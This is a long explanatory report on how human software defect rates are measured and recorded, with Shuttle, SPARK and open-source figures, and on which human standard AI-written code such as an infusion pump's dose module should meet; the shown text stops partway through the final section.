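# Human defect baselines for judging whether AI-written code is safe to deploy

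## What a human defect baseline is and how defects are counted

A human defect baseline is the rate at which a specified group of people, following a specified process, make or overlook errors in code at a given stage of the work. Companies have long used such rates to plan testing and compare projects. Now that AI systems write a good deal of software, the same rates can serve as the standard that AI-written code has to meet before anyone relies on it.

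Relying on a human defect baseline is a serious matter when the software can hurt someone. Suppose a team builds infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and must accept or reject an AI-written module that calculates the dose. Nobody can promise that the module is free of errors, but the team would have shipped one from the company's own programmers after the usual checks without such a promise. So the obvious rule is to accept the AI's module if it is at least as good as the programmers' would have been. To apply that rule, the team needs an error rate for the programmers, an error rate for the AI, and a reason to think both rates measure the same thing.

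### Defects, failures and densities

A defect, often called a fault, is a mistake in the code that can make the program behave wrongly on some input. A failure occurs when an input triggers a defect and the running program behaves wrongly. If the pump's code divides by the patient's weight without guarding against zero, the missing guard is a defect from the day the programmer saves the file. The failure occurs when a nurse leaves the weight blank, which may happen in the first week or never. Definitions vary, so anyone using a published defect rate needs to check which problems it includes. *Software Metrics Programs*, a 1999 guide, uses "defect" for both faults and failures, while Malaiya (2025), in *Software Reliability*, defines a defect as something that requires a corrective action.

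Defect density is the number of defects divided by the size of the code, usually in thousands of lines (KLOC). In an invented example, programmers make 100 mistakes while writing a pump's 5,000-line dose module. These are the injected defects, 20 per KLOC. Unit tests, which exercise one small piece of code at a time, find 60 of them, so 40 residual defects remain after that check. Colleagues then read the code and find 24 of the 40. The review yield, the share of the defects present that a review finds, is therefore 60%. System testing, which exercises the whole pump, removes 11 of the remaining 16. The last five ship with the product and are the delivered defects, 1 per KLOC.

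Yield is harder to measure in real projects because nobody knows how many defects were there for the reviewers to find. In *Software Quality Metrics*, Capers Jones (2012) recommends a similar measure, defect removal efficiency, which is the percentage of bugs that a company finds before release rather than after. Both measures depend on the missed defects being found later. If no user ever runs into the pump's last five defects, the company will count 24 finds out of 35 known defects and record a yield of 69%, when the true yield was 60%.

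An integrity level is a safety standard's ranking of software by the harm its failure could cause. In IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, the highest level is SIL 4. In the pump, the code that computes the dose would rank well above the code that dims the display, and a defect rate that is tolerable in the display code may be unacceptable in the dose code.

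### Stage, unit, severity and search effort

A figure such as "two defects per KLOC" (thousand lines of code) is useful as a baseline only if we know when the defects were counted, which lines of code and which defects were included, and how thoroughly people looked for them.

In the invented example, the density falls from 20 to 1 without any change in the programmers. Recorded figures fall about as far. Malaiya lists 16 defects per KLOC as typical at the start of unit testing and 2 as the most often cited figure for release. McConnell's *Code Complete*, quoted in Bugayenko's *Defects Density*, puts Microsoft's rate at 10 to 20 per KLOC during in-house testing and 0.5 in the released product. A team that compares raw AI output with a released human product is therefore measuring the effect of testing as well as the difference between the authors. The AI's code could show ten times the defect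 density even if the AI made fewer errors per line than the human programmers did. A fair comparison sets first drafts against first drafts, or puts both through the same checks and counts the defects that remain.

The unit matters just as much, and even "a line" can be counted in different ways. Malaiya leaves comments out. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, cites one company's rate per thousand source lines, including comments and annotations, and another author's rate per thousand executable lines. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, point out that a line of assembly language, which spells out single machine instructions, is not comparable in effort, functionality or complexity to a line in a high-level language. A team can also count defects per function, which suits an AI that fills in one function at a time. For maintenance, it can count per change, such as the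 number of pull requests (proposed code changes that go to review before merging) in a hundred that introduce a defect. Safety standards state their most demanding targets per hour of operation, and a team can use that unit too, but it counts failures instead of defects.

A baseline can change more than tenfold depending on which severities it counts. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, cites a British Ministry of Defence study that estimated 1.4 safety-critical and 23 non-critical faults per KLOC in the software of the C-130J transport aircraft. An AI-written module with 5 defects of all kinds per KLOC looks worse than the human code if the baseline is 1.4, but much better if it is the total of 24.4. Either comparison is sound only if the team classifies the AI's defects by the same severity scheme.

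A defect count also depends on how thoroughly inspectors look and when they stop. In a 1988 guide that Bugayenko also quotes, the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, warned that a low defect density may indicate a good process and a good product, or simply a bad process. It advised checking the inspections before trusting the number. Thomas (2021), in *Analysis of some Work Breakdown Structure projects*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, recalls the review of the Chinook helicopter's engine-control software. In 1993 the contractor EDS-SCICON stopped after examining 18% of the code and finding 486 anomalies, so the review can't establish a defect density for the whole program.

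Records from one real system show how much these choices can change a verdict. *Software Metrics Programs* lists the system's defects by module, from independent testing to six months after delivery. The organisation had traced each defect and wanted to know which modules were bad. Five of the seventeen modules are enough to show the difficulty.

| Module | All defects | Size (KLOC) | All defects per KLOC | Before release | After release | After release, per KLOC |
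|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 68 | 5 | 13.6 | 65 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Q | 65 | 15 | 4.3 | 65 | 0 | 0.0 |
| P | 50 | 6 | 8.3 | 15 | 35 | 5.8 |
| A | 15 | 1 | 15.0 | 15 | 0 | 0.0 |
| C | 11 | 2 | 5.5 | 0 | 11 | 5.5 |

Modules L and Q have the most defects by raw count. Modules A and L have the most relative to their size, since Q is simply large. If only defects that customers ran into are counted, C and P are the worst, and A and Q have none. Module C had no known defects on the day of release. If an AI had written C and a programmer had written A, the team could have reached opposite conclusions about the two from the same records, depending on which count it used.

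### Why a tool's warning is not a confirmed defect

An anomaly in a review like the Chinook one is something an inspector questions, and it may or may not turn out to be a defect. The same is true of a warning from a static-analysis tool, which reads code without running it and flags patterns that often indicate a problem. Suppose the tool warns that a function in the pump takes a parameter and never uses it. The parameter may be a harmless leftover, or it may be the patient's kidney function, which the dose formula should include and whose omission could kill the patient. The tool can't distinguish these cases because the difference depends on what the function is supposed to do. Confirming a defect requires a person to examine the code or a test to fail. The tool also misses defects that match no pattern, such as a wrong constant in a formula.

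The distinction matters for comparisons between people and AI, because some of the largest ones count findings. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-generated functions. They counted warnings from the tools Pylint, PMD and Clang-Tidy as defects and sorted them into standard categories. Unused parameters were typical of the defects in the AI code. They also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set they had picked for being prone to such warnings. They report defects on roughly two thirds of the tasks, but these are tool warnings, so the result does not show that two thirds of the programs would misbehave.

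Bugayenko quotes a 2005 study by Nagappan and Ball in which the density of static-analysis findings correlated with the density of defects that testing found before release. That is a good reason to use findings to decide which components to inspect first, but it doesn't establish how many defects to expect from a given number of findings. The correlation also comes from human-written code, and it may not hold for AI-written code that triggers different warnings.

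### When one author writes shorter code

Density per KLOC also penalizes concise code, which matters little when comparing two human teams with similar habits but a great deal when comparing people with AI. Suppose people write 1,000 functions in 20,000 lines with 40 defects, and an AI writes 1,000 functions that do the same jobs in 10,000 lines, also with 40 defects. Both have 0.04 defects per function, but the people have 2 per KLOC and the AI has 4. Under a rule of "no more than the human density", the AI's code would be rejected because it is shorter. It would be rejected even if it had only 30 defects, since that is still 3 per KLOC. A difference in length this large is realistic, as AI-generated functions were roughly half as long as human ones in the comparison by Improta and colleagues.

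Comparing programming languages produces the same distortion. Function points measure the size of software by what it does for its user, and Malaiya gives medians of 99 lines of C and 53 lines of Java per function point. At 0.1 defects per function point, a C program has about 1 defect per thousand lines, while a Java program with the same functionality and the same number of defects has about 1.9. Capers Jones classes lines of code as a bad metric and function points as a good one because of results like this.

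For an accept-or-reject decision, defects per function are a better guide than defects per line, provided that each pair of functions does the same job. The pump needs its dose calculation whatever its length, and the patient is exposed to the defects in it, not to their density. The same-job condition matters because code can be short either because it is economical or because the author left out the check for a blank weight. *Software Metrics Programs* counts omissions as faults, and a fair count must too, or an author who skips the awkward cases gets a better score. Length can also distort defects per line with no AI involved. In several of the projects that Bugayenko and Malaiya cite, small modules had more defects per line than large ones, so an author who writes short functions may look worse per KLOC for that reason alone.

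### Why a count of defects predicts danger poorly

Even with an accurate count of the delivered defects in both authors' modules, the team does not know how often either module will fail. The classic evidence is an analysis that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984. Adams took the faults that customers had reported in nine IBM mainframe products between 1975 and 1980 and used the machines' running time to estimate how often each fault would cause a failure. According to *Software Metrics Programs*, about 34% of the known faults in each product led to failures with a mean time to occurrence of more than 5,000 years. Less than 2% caused frequent failures, with a mean time below five years.

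Ladkin reports the same finding in different units. A third of the reports concerned faults that would appear less than once in 60,000 operational months (5,000 years). Littlewood puts the share of "5000-year" bugs at more than 60%. The lower figure is safer to use because two accounts agree on exactly a third, and it is enough to support the argument.

In a program with 1,000 such faults, these proportions would give 340 rare faults and 15 frequent ones. The rare faults would together cause at most 340/5,000, or 0.068, failures per year of running, which is about one every fifteen years. The frequent ones would cause at least 15/5, or three, a year. Fixing the 15 frequent faults would therefore prevent far more failures than fixing all 340 rare ones, even though it would lower the defect density by only 1.5% instead of 34%. Adams similarly concluded that most of the benefit of preventive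 fixes comes from a small number of high-rate defects that turn up early in a product's life.

Nagel and Skrivan found the same unevenness in a laboratory experiment, *Software reliability*. They ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs to estimate each error's failure rate, and the rates varied widely. One coding mistake accounted for around 80% of the wrong outputs in their tests and a second for another 16%, according to *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026), a post on Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering data.

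Defect counts from before release are an even weaker guide. *Software Metrics Programs* describes a large telecommunications system in which about 80% of the faults found before release were in modules that had no faults afterwards. Fenton and Neil conclude that a high fault density before release more probably indicates extensive testing than poor quality. However, Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013) repeated the research behind that conclusion on five releases of another telecommunications system and found that patterns of fault-proneness persisted from one test phase to the next. Those patterns may not continue after release, because test phases resemble each other more than they resemble use by customers.

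The rare defects Adams describes can still be dangerous in a medical device. The 5,000 years are years of running time, and a manufacturer with 100,000 pumps in constant use accumulates 100,000 such years every year. A single 5,000-year defect would therefore cause about 20 failures a year, which might mean 20 restarted jobs on a mainframe but could mean 20 overdoses if the defect is in a dose calculation. Defect density doesn't measure how often a defect causes a failure or how much harm the failure does. Adams's proportions also describe software that people wrote half a century ago. If an AI's mistakes tend to fall on more or less heavily used paths through the code than human mistakes do, AI-written and human-written code with the same defect count will fail at different rates.

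### The objection about usage

Derek Jones (2021), who writes Shape of Code, goes further and argues that a figure for defects per KLOC is meaningless without usage data. A program can have zero known defects because it has no users, or a great many because it has millions. Jones was replying to Thomas, who had asked the safety engineers' list for data on how many defects per KLOC programmers put in and then catch during development. Thomas answered that use after release has no bearing on those defects. Jones responded that catching a defect also takes some form of use, and that he could produce programs with zero defects per KLOC "simply by putting zero effort into detecting defects".

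Jones has since shown evidence that failures depend on what users do. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) tests AI-written programs that use simulated radar tracks to decide whether a missile is approaching. The original experimenters drew the track coordinates evenly from a fixed range. Jones drew them from distributions that bunch the points closer together, without changing the code, and the failure rate of three of the programs rose by up to 3.9 times. A program written in Python did not follow that pattern, so the direction of the change depends on the particular mistake. An earlier Shape of Code post fits a curve to data on 14,565 programs in a release of the Debian operating system, with reported faults growing as the number of installations to the power 0.3. Ten times the installations go with about twice the reports, though the scatter is huge.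 The same post cites a study in which 42.6% of fault reports were misclassified and did not describe faults in the code.

The objection is right about most published defect densities, and the usage data needed to address it is seldom available. Adams could estimate failure rates because IBM charged customers by machine usage and therefore kept usage records. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls that dataset tiny but one of the few publicly available ones that include usage.

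A team comparing two authors can hold constant the effort spent finding defects, even if it doesn't know how effective that effort is. If the human-written and AI-written modules go through the same tests on the same inputs, and the same reviewers spend the same hours on each without knowing who wrote which, then differences in effort can't explain a difference in the counts. The result shows which author left more defects that those checks could find, but not how dangerous the remaining defects are. For a similar reason, *Software Metrics Programs* advises that defect density after release has some merit as a quality measure when people record failures under well-specified conditions, such as the first 100 hours of operation by an experienced user.

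The other reply is a mathematical argument that the count itself helps predict failures. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program that starts with N faults and runs for a time t, with each fault corrected the first time it causes a failure. A fault with failure rate λ remains after time t with probability e<sup>−λt</sup>, so its expected contribution to the failure rate from then on is λe<sup>−λt</sup>. This is small when λ is large, because the fault has almost certainly caused a failure and been corrected, and small when λ is tiny, because the fault rarely causes a failure. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. The program's expected failure rate is therefore at most N/(et), whatever the failure rates of the individual faults.

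For the pump with five delivered defects, a million hours of use would lower the bound to 5/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or one failure in about 540,000 hours. The bound depends on the number of faults and the hours of use, not on the number of lines of code, so forty defects in 10,000 lines and forty in 20,000 get the same bound for the same hours of use. This is another reason to prefer defect counts for the same job over counts per KLOC.

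How far the bound can be trusted depends on its assumptions. N has to be the number of defects present, but a team knows only the number found. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a document that declines to give guidance on predicting reliability from development measures such as the defect detection rate, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". With five defects, the bound requires about 1.8 billion hours of use to reach one failure in a billion hours, the rate Ladkin gives for the most critical aircraft systems, and no team has that many hours before deployment. Some departures from the assumptions matter less. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if engineers need several failures to track down each fault, the bound grows by that multiple, and that a faulty fix makes little difference in the long run. They also tested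 the theory on three experimental programs with 31 distinct faults between them, and most of the observed times to failure were longer than the bound required. The inputs, however, have to stay the same. When a program enters a new mode of use, its hours in that mode start from zero, so a pump with years of service on adult wards has almost no relevant hours when a hospital first uses it for newborns.

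## Human defect rates on record

Published defect rates for human-written code range from zero to about 100 per thousand lines. Much of that spread comes from differences in when people counted defects, which lines of code they included and how long they looked, rather than from the programmers' skill.

The highest rates come from counting the defects that programmers introduce as they write code. In the Personal Software Process, a training method devised by Watts Humphrey of the Software Engineering Institute, programmers log every mistake they make. Humphrey usually summarized the results as about one defect in every ten lines. The logs include errors that a compiler catches within seconds, so the figure is a poor guide to how many defects reach customers.

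Counts from software in use are far lower. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected the bugs that maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months. *Space Shuttle GPCF* (Ogletree, 2001) gives the contractor's own rate for the Shuttle's flight software. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015), written by someone who had tested that software, counts errors that surfaced years after they first flew. The lowest rates come from Praxis, a British company that writes critical software in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language that lets tools prove facts about a program. Chapman (2002), a Praxis engineer, reported 0.04 defects per KLOC after delivery for one project, which *Recent Results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK* (Praxis High Integrity Systems, 2005) lists with four others.

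| Source | Defects per KLOC | Stage | Lines counted | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humphrey, Personal Software Process | about 100 | Injected | New and changed | Programmers log their own mistakes |
| McConnell, in Malaiya | 15–50 | Delivered | Not stated | Summary of an "industry average" |
| C-130J aircraft, in Littlewood | 24.4, of which 1.4 safety-critical | Aircraft software | Not stated | Estimate in a Ministry of Defence study |
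| McConnell, other version | 1–25 | Delivered | Not stated | Summary of an "industry average" |
| Capers Jones, US average | about 7.6 for C | Delivered | Converted from function points | Consultant's records |
| 109 projects, in Malaiya | mean 7.5, median 4 | Mixed | Varies | Pooled from earlier studies |
| Paina and colleagues | 2.2 | In use, over 18 months | Source code without tests | Bug fixes traced back to older code |
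| Shuttle in 1986, Orr | over 0.7 | In use | Whole program | Errors found in the next 25 years |
| Microsoft, in Malaiya | 0.5 | Released | Not stated | McConnell, citing a 1992 source |
| Shuttle, about 1996–2001, Ogletree | under 0.1 | "Product defects" | Modified lines only | Contractor's records |
| MULTOS CA, Chapman | 0.04 | After delivery | Whole system | Developer's count |
| Tokeneer, Praxis High Integrity Systems | 0 | Finished system | Core program | Developer's count |

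### Where the averages come from

The most widely repeated average, from McConnell's *Code Complete*, is quoted as either 1 to 25 errors per thousand delivered lines or, by Malaiya, 15 to 50. A project with 10 errors per thousand lines is ordinary by the first range and unusually good by the second. McConnell was summarising other people's work, and neither range comes with a dataset that readers can check.

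Malaiya names no study for the often-cited release figure of 2 defects per KLOC, or for the 0.33 given for "highly tested programs". The same lecture lists "modern industry standards" of less than 0.1 for critical software, 1 to 3 for high-quality enterprise systems and up to 10 for typical business applications. These come from a 2024 web guide by Sara Verdi, an engineer at the software company Graphite, and Malaiya cites no measurements for them. The limit for critical software matches the figure long attributed to the Shuttle and may have come from it.

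There are few public measurements of defect rates in embedded software, such as the code in brakes and pumps. The C-130J estimate is one of them. A team that wants a baseline for embedded software will probably have to build one from its own records.

The average based on the most data comes from Shah, Morisio and Torchiano's 2012 review of 109 projects. Malaiya reports its mean as 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC) and its median as 4. A few projects with high defect rates raise the mean, so the median better describes a typical project. However, the projects did not all count the same things as defects or count them at the same stage, and pooling the data doesn't correct for these differences.

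Programmers differ in their defect rates, but there is little evidence on how much. Malaiya cites work by Takahashi and Kamayachi in which defect density fell by about 14% for each year of the team's experience, up to seven years, which compounds to a drop of about 65%. Malaiya also multiplies the expected density by 0.4 for a highly skilled team and by 2.5 for a weak one, but concedes that there are no good quantitative studies of skill.

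### The criticism of Capers Jones's figures

The best-known American averages, from Capers Jones, are about five defects per function point, of which companies remove 85% before release, leaving 0.75. With Malaiya's medians for lines of code per function point, that works out to about 7.6 delivered defects per KLOC for C and about 14 for Java. These totals include mistakes in requirements, designs and documents as well as code, so they overstate the rate for code alone.

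The main objection to Jones's defect figures is that outsiders can't check them. Jones drew on records from consulting clients and published the averages without the project data, so other researchers can't see how a client defined a defect, how many projects went into an average or how much of a figure is Jones's own estimate. Companies that pay a consultant to measure their software are also unlikely to be typical.

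The way Jones presents numbers adds to the difficulty. In the 2012 paper, Jones gives the typical cost of a defect as $250 when found during requirements, $500 during design, $1,250 during coding and testing, and $5,000 after release. These round numbers look like a rule of thumb, and Jones introduces them only as a pattern that data from various studies "resembles". Jones quotes these costs to criticize them, arguing that the cost per defect is always lowest where bugs are most numerous, because fixed costs such as writing the tests don't shrink when there are fewer bugs to find. That argument holds whatever the true dollar amounts are, but a baseline needs accurate amounts.

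Other researchers' estimates also draw on Jones's data. Malaiya's model multiplies the expected defect density by 1.5 for a company with an ad hoc process and by 0.05 for one at the highest level of process maturity. Malaiya cites "Jones, Keene, Motorola data" as the basis for these multipliers. Agreement between such a model and Jones's averages is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

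### The dispute over the Shuttle figure

Two defect figures are often cited for the Space Shuttle's software. The figure of 0.1 defects per KLOC appears in a 1997 article by Binder, who took it from a 1989 piece in the trade magazine *Datamation*. Malaiya traced the other, "0 defects in 500,000 lines of code", to *Code Complete*. In a 1996 *Fast Company* article, Charles Fishman wrote that the last three releases, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each and that the last 11 had 17 in total.

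The claim that the Space Shuttle's software had no errors in flight is false. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson calls it part of a mythology in *Learning from the Past to Face the Risks of Today*, published in Communications of the ACM. None of the errors destroyed a Shuttle, but some nearly caused the loss of expensive hardware.

The other figures are harder to judge because they use different denominators. Fishman's count of 17 errors in 11 releases is about 1.5 per release. Dividing by the whole program gives 0.004 errors per KLOC, but most of those lines had been flying unchanged for years. Ogletree divides by modified lines, which is more sensible, though sources disagree on how many there were. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) puts the average at about 45,000 per release, which gives 0.03 errors per KLOC. Ogletree describes a typical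 release as changing 2% to 3% of the program, or roughly 10,000 lines, which gives about 0.15. The highest of these rates for the same 17 errors is almost forty times the lowest.

Zelkowitz and Rus also published the developer's defect reports by release. For the nine releases whose size they give, there were 1,025 reports on 403,600 modified lines, or 2.5 per KLOC. They class 200 of these as late, or 0.5 per KLOC. Even the full count leaves out mistakes that programmers caught before a module joined a build of the whole program, because tracking began only then.

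That 0.5 may or may not contradict Ogletree's figure of under 0.1, depending on what "late" means. In one passage, Zelkowitz and Rus apply the word to problems found after the developer released the software to NASA. Elsewhere they describe a NASA measure that counts problems as late from 400 days before release, and their totals match the scores on that measure. If the earlier date applies, the late problems include many that the developer's own testers found before delivery, and the two figures are compatible.

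### How the Shuttle team reached its rate

The process behind the number was slow and expensive. Ogletree reports that each release took about nine months to agree requirements, ten to design and code, eight to verify and nine to prepare for particular missions. Within IBM, the original developer, separate groups checked the requirements, wrote the code, tested it and assembled the release, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). The group doing detailed testing treated the changed code as untested. They had to run every changed segment on real flight computers and match each change to a requirement.

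From 1988 an independent contractor also reviewed the most critical functions, mainly those for ascent and descent. NASA spent a further six to nine months testing each delivered release with flight hardware and training crews on it. Training also revealed defects. In September 1981 the crew of the second mission was practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four primary computers locked up. According to Orr, the first mission had flown with the same defect, which caused a lockup only if the third engine failed between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second.

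According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), the team responded to each fault by removing it, finding its root cause, correcting the process weakness that had let it through and searching the rest of the program for similar faults. About 275 people supported the work. Zelkowitz and Rus put the independent contractor's budget at $3 million to $3.5 million a year, around 3% of the total, so the whole effort cost more than $100 million a year. With roughly one release a year, that is more than $2,000 for every modified line, although the money also paid for test software and mission preparation.

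The effort seems to have reduced the worst defects. Zelkowitz and Rus count 17 errors of the highest severity in released software, ten of which flew. Nine of the ten flew before independent checking began in 1988, and the other was in code that never ran. Better computers probably helped too. Before the first flight, Orr had three hours of machine time each weekend for a test that took 18 hours to run, and testing capacity didn't expand greatly until around 1991.

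The rate applies to small changes to a program the team had known for decades. Ogletree's paper describes what happened when the same people had to write something new. In 1999 NASA approved a filter for hazardous commands to the Shuttle's cargo, the largest change to that part of the software in more than ten years. The code reached the testers with more errors than anyone had expected, and delivery slipped by two months. A newly written module for an infusion pump is more like the filter than like a routine Shuttle release, whether a person or an AI writes it.

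### SPARK and the figure of 0.04

The rate of 0.04 defects per thousand lines, which Chapman gives as four in 100,000, comes from MULTOS CA, a system that supports the security of smart cards. Only "a significant proportion" of the system was written in Ada and SPARK, so the rate reflects a mix of languages and Praxis's whole development method, Correctness by Construction. Praxis High Integrity Systems (2006) lists the rate beside a one-year warranty, so the count probably covers defects the customer reported in about a year. Praxis doesn't give the hours of use, but the customer required six months of non-stop operation, so the system is unlikely to have sat idle.

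Four defects are too few to fix a rate precisely. If defects turn up independently, a count of four is compatible with an expected number from about 1 to 10, or a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 per KLOC. Rates on the company's other projects vary more than that. Praxis High Integrity Systems lists 0.75 defects per KLOC for a system of 197,000 lines in 1992, 0.22 for 27,000 lines in 1997, 0.05 for 39,000 lines in 2001 and zero for 10,000 lines in 2003. Five projects are too few to tell whether the company improved or its later projects were easier.

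The project with a recorded defect rate of zero is Tokeneer, an identification station that controls entry to a secure area. Praxis built it as a demonstration for the US National Security Agency. According to Praxis Critical Systems' *Security by Construction Engineering Software to Exceed EAL5* (2004), engineers first analysed the requirements and security threats. They then wrote the specification and design in Z, a mathematical notation less ambiguous than English, and the code in SPARK. Barnes, in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*, adds that they proved the absence of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, and proved some properties of the whole system. The system was then tested against its specification and tested again independently.

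The work took eight part-time people a year, at 38 lines of core code a day. The checks found no defects in the code and two in the user manual. Barnes, who worked for the company, writes that the project has "stood up well" to intense scrutiny since its public release.

Tokeneer suggests that a team can reach very low defect rates without a Shuttle-sized budget, at least for a small program with a stable specification. But zero defects in only 9,939 lines is limited evidence of a very low rate. At a true rate of 0.3 defects per KLOC, a program of that size would average three defects and still have none about 5% of the time. On the count alone, Tokeneer's true defect rate could be several times that of MULTOS CA.

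### Why recorded rates are lower bounds

A recorded defect rate counts only defects that somebody found, recognised and wrote down. Adams's IBM data showed that many defects cause a failure less than once in thousands of years of running, so records will miss most of those unless someone finds them by reading the code.

When Challenger was lost in January 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the Shuttle's flight software had been in service and under test for nearly five years. Orr reports that it still contained over 300 errors, which were found over the next 25 years. In a program of about 420,000 lines, that is at least 0.7 errors per thousand lines. In March 1986, testers found one that had been present since the first flight and had flown on 24 missions. If the crew had needed to make a particular change of emergency plan within a second and a half of a fuel valve operation, the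 error would have left the control jets without fuel, and switching to the backup software would not have helped.

Paina and colleagues show how slowly defect counts grow in ordinary software. They took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as of 1 January 2025 and used an AI model to search the next 18 months of changes for fixes to bugs that were already present on that date. They found 2,457 such bugs in about 1.14 million lines, or 2.2 per KLOC. From the pace of the fixes, they estimate that maintainers will have fixed 7,200 to 9,400 of the original bugs after ten years, or 6 to 8 per KLOC. The 18-month count is only a quarter to a third of that estimated ten-year total.

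The same data shows how much a recorded defect rate depends on how hard people look for bugs. Sqlglot, which parses database queries, had 10.3 bugs per KLOC, while Pygments, which colours source code for display, had 0.33. Sqlglot's maintainers also made 979 bug-fixing changes in the period, compared with 46 for Pygments. Sqlglot may well be the buggier program, but much of the thirtyfold gap could come from how much attention the maintainers gave to bugs.

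These counts contain errors. When Paina and colleagues checked 100 of the bugs by hand, they rejected 12. The code also isn't entirely human-written, since some contributors were using AI assistants by the start of 2025.

### What AI tools find in old human code

AI tools are now finding software flaws that people had missed. By mid-November 2026, security databases had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck also counted the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of those its models have found, with 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Neither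 the database total nor the ledger counts can be converted into a defect density, because nobody has totalled the lines of code searched, and not every reported flaw has been confirmed. But they suggest that earlier records of human-written code omitted many flaws.

Paina and colleagues had ten AI models search the 20 projects for bugs, a few files at a time, and compared the results with the maintainers' fixes. The best run found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. No more than 8.1% of any run's findings matched a fix, but most of the unmatched findings appear to be real bugs. A panel of AI judges, told to demonstrate each bug on realistic input, confirmed 84% of a sample of them. In the cases that both could decide, a human grader who didn't know the panel's verdicts agreed with 93% of them.

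One run of GPT-5.6 Sol produced 6,675 findings, of which about 6,200 matched no fix. If 84% of those are real, they add about 5,200 bugs to the maintainers' 2,457 and raise the human rate from 2.2 to 6.7 bugs per KLOC. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the 84% is an average across several models and the calculation assumes that the run seldom reported the same bug twice. It also leaves out bugs that both the maintainers and the model missed.

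The models and the maintainers found different kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the models' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing branches, where the program doesn't handle a kind of input it should support, made up 7.7% of the models' findings and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a specific environment or when someone looks at the output. Even within one type of bug, the findings from two runs of the same model typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes.

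Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the present pace, maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the models' valid findings unfixed for at least ten years. They take the difference in defect types as a sign of what maintainers care about. That is plausible for a charting library, where a wrong result on an odd input may bother nobody. It is less reassuring for an infusion pump, where wrong arithmetic and unhandled extreme values, both of which the models reported more often, could produce a wrong dose.

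A team comparing defect rates in human-written and AI-written code has to search both with the same tool. If it took the human rate from old bug reports and the AI's rate from a fresh search by an AI tool, the search would find a kind of defect in the AI's code that the bug reports had largely missed in the human code. The AI would then look worse even if the two were equally good.

### Ranges to use

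Ordinary human practice delivers roughly 1 to 10 recorded defects per KLOC. This range includes the median and mean of the 109 projects, as well as the 18-month count and ten-year estimate from Paina and colleagues. It is fairly reliable for recorded defects because the figures come from many projects and several methods. The actual number of defects is higher, perhaps three or more times as high where the count covers only a year or two of use.

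Good practice produces around 0.2 to 1 defects per KLOC, though the evidence for this is much thinner. The range comes from McConnell's figure for Microsoft, which goes back to a single source from 1992, Praxis's two earlier projects, and the errors left in the Shuttle software in 1986. Any of these figures could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and no one could tell.

The best recorded defect rates are 0.04 per thousand lines of code, for MULTOS CA, and 0.1, for the Space Shuttle software. The developers reported both rates themselves. The MULTOS CA rate is based on four defects, and the Shuttle rate applies to small changes in a mature program. A baseline of 0.1 is safer than 0.04, but neither rate has been shown to hold for new embedded code.

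For a 5,000-line dose module, these ranges mean 5 to 50 known defects after delivery under ordinary practice, 1 to 5 under good practice and fewer than one under the best. About six in ten such modules would have no known defects at a rate of 0.1 per KLOC, and more than a third would have none at 0.2 per KLOC. A single module with no known defects therefore can't show which of the two rates its author achieves.

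## Choosing which human standard AI-written code should meet

Recorded human defect rates range from several per KLOC to almost none, so the choice of standard can decide whether AI-written code passes. Suppose an AI has written the infusion pump's 5,000-line dose module. Suppose the team also knows that the AI delivers 0.5 defects per KLOC, or 2.5 in a module of this size, and that the company's programmers, with its usual checks, deliver 0.3 per KLOC. The team could hold the module to any of five standards.

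| Standard | Most delivered defects allowed per KLOC | Verdict on 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The average developer | 4, the median of 109 projects | Accept |
| The team and process that would otherwise do the job | 0.3, assumed for this company | Reject |
| The best human practice on record | 0.1, the Shuttle's rate | Reject |
| Stricter than any human standard | 0.01, assumed | Reject |
| No human comparison, only the same obligations whoever wrote the code | No limit | Depends on the evidence about the module |

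If the company's programmers delivered 0.8 instead of 0.3, the AI's module would pass the comparison with them too.

### The average developer

The average programmer's defect rate is the easiest standard to defend in public. Hospitals and banks already run software that ordinary programmers wrote, and if an AI makes fewer errors than those programmers, using it in their place reduces defects in the software these institutions run. There is also more data on the average than on any other human rate.

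But an average programmer wouldn't be writing the dose module. At the median of 4 defects per KLOC, a 5,000-line module would ship with 20 defects, while this company's programmers would ship one with 1.5. Accepting the AI's module because its 2.5 defects are fewer than the average of 20 would give patients one more defect than the company's programmers would. The average is a suitable standard for software that average developers write and whose failures hurt nobody, such as an internal reporting tool.

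### The team and process that would otherwise do the job

The most direct comparison is between the AI's module and the one the company would otherwise have shipped, each after the company's reviews and tests, because patients will get one or the other.

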